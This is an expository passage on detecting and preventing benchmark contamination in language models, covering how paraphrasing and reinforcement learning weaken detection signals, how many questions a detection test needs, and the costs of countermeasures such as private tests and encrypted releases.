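Rewording a leaked question weakens its trace in a model's probabilities but doesn't erase it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, further trained a small Pythia model on data that included four copies of each of 200 SQuAD questions. They measured how much better the model predicted these questions than 200 others, and subtracted the same difference for a model trained without the copies.

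| Form of the added questions | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Exact text with answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answer without the question | −0.01 |

The order was the same in all five repetitions. The version with only the answers left no measurable trace. CoDeC seems less sensitive to wording. Its scores for MMLU rose sharply even when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on altered or incomplete versions of the questions.

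Reinforcement learning can hide contamination that was detectable before. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, including solutions to half of the questions in six science and mathematics benchmarks. A method based on average log-probability could then distinguish the leaked questions from the others with an AUC of 75%. The AUC fell to 61% after a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, and longer training brought it close to 50%, which is chance level.

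Much of the inflation remained after a short run of reinforcement learning. Before the run, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks and a clean model averaged 38.4%, a gap of 8.8 points. Afterward, the averages were 45.6% and 40.5%, a gap of 5.1 points.

The main cause seems to be clipping, the limit that many reinforcement-learning algorithms place on how far one update can change a token's probability. When the researchers removed this limit, the AUC fell by only 2 points. According to their analysis, clipping makes training raise the probability of correct answers more for unseen questions than for leaked ones, so the two groups look alike. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the leak.

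Leaks at the end of training can also be hard to find. When the researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model based on Llama 8B on benchmark questions with full solutions, its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Most of the ten detection methods they tried could barely tell the leaked questions from the others. The model had become more confident about both, much as training on half of the MuSR mysteries had helped Olmo 3 with the other half. The researchers did not test CoDeC, which might have flagged the benchmark as a whole.

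Methods based on probability have another problem if the questions leak during reinforcement learning, because this kind of training rewards good answers and does not directly raise the probability of a fixed text (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, 2025). But in the Qwen experiment, adding the benchmark questions only at this stage didn't noticeably raise the score, at least over a short run.

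Contamination can still be detected after some kinds of later training. Lau and colleagues' method worked just as well on Pythia models after fine-tuning and training on human preferences, and only slightly worse on OLMo 7B, where its AUC fell from 91% to 86%.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

A test that finds nothing may simply have had little chance of finding anything. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for planning a test. Let α be the share of questions that leaked and e the average difference in score between a leaked and a clean question, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an investigator needs about

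m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. Using the differences that they measured for exact copies (1.01) and paraphrases (0.70) gives these numbers:

| Share of questions leaked | Questions needed, exact copies | Questions needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 50 |
| 20% | 150 | 320 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 5,000 |

HumanEval has 164 questions and an AIME exam has 15, so a contamination test on either could easily miss a serious leak. Shihab and colleagues tried the formula in nine settings, and the number of questions it gave was too small every time. When only the answers leaked, e was close to zero, so no benchmark would be large enough to detect the leak.

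An outsider can't measure e for a closed model, because that requires texts known to be in the training data and similar texts that are not. A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little without an estimate of how large a leak would have to be for the test to detect it. Even a positive result may show that questions leaked without showing that the leak raised the score, as with the Llemma models on GSM8K.

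### Why ROT13 and chess would pass

Almost none of these methods would have flagged GPT-4's ROT13 score. The encoded sentences were probably not in its training data, so a search would have found no match, and the model could not have completed them from memory. There was also no published file whose order it could have learned. The same is largely true of new chess games, but not of published chess puzzles.

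ConStat's result would depend on the reference test. If the reference were new sentences in ROT13, ConStat would show no inflation. If it were rot-2, GPT-4's score would fall from 51% to 2%. But if the other models in the comparison also did much better on ROT13 than on rot-2, ConStat would treat this gap as normal and might not flag GPT-4.

CoDeC could give a high score to a set of chess games in PGN because it responds to familiar kinds of text. The score would correctly indicate that the model had trained on many game records, but not whether those records included the test games. These methods mainly detect traces of particular questions. Comparing a model's performance on common and rare versions of a task, as researchers did with shift ciphers, is a more direct way to detect exposure to the task itself.

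### Prevention and its costs

Benchmark makers can keep their questions private and let a trusted organization run the tests. This keeps the questions off the web, but other researchers cannot check the results themselves. Makers can also replace the questions regularly or generate new ones for each test, as Musawi and Lu do with ciphers. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, constant updates take a lot of work and make progress harder to track, since the scores come from a different test each year.

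Some precautions take almost no effort. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before publishing and to say that they have done so, which would make the order test valid. Makers can also publish an encrypted test file with the key beside it, so that web crawlers do not collect readable questions. That stops accidental copying, but anyone who decrypts the file can still post its contents elsewhere.

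If a test has already leaked, an evaluator can remove the suspect questions. Chai and colleagues object that this changes the benchmark and never catches every leak. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions leaked, and a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones. The evaluator would remove 120 leaked and 80 clean questions, leaving 800 questions, 80 of them leaked. The leaked share would fall only from 20% to 10%, and the scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

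Other methods keep the questions and try to stop the model from using what it memorized. One of them, TED, samples many answers and adjusts for signs of memorization. In Chai and colleagues' tests, it reduced the contaminated Mistral model's accuracy on leaked MMLU questions from 89% to 22%, well below the clean model's 45%. On TruthfulQA, it left the score at 54%, far above the clean model's 29%. Chai and colleagues' own method slightly changes the numbers that represent the question inside the model. It requires the model's weights and a less contaminated version for comparison, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

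Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it stores numbers that it needs to write an answer. Benchmark makers would release these numbers instead of the text, so developers would have no words to train on. But one model can't directly use another's numbers, so evaluators would have to translate them for each model they test. Translation errors could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

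Each countermeasure stops only some kinds of leak, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by which countermeasure it defeats. Developers can help by reporting how much of each benchmark they found in their training data and how their model scored on the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends also reporting what the investigator had access to, the method's false-alarm rate, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. Zarzecki and colleagues consider openness about training data the most reliable basis for trusting a score. This openness also demands the most from developers, because readers can verify an overlap report only if the company publishes the data or lets an outsider search it.
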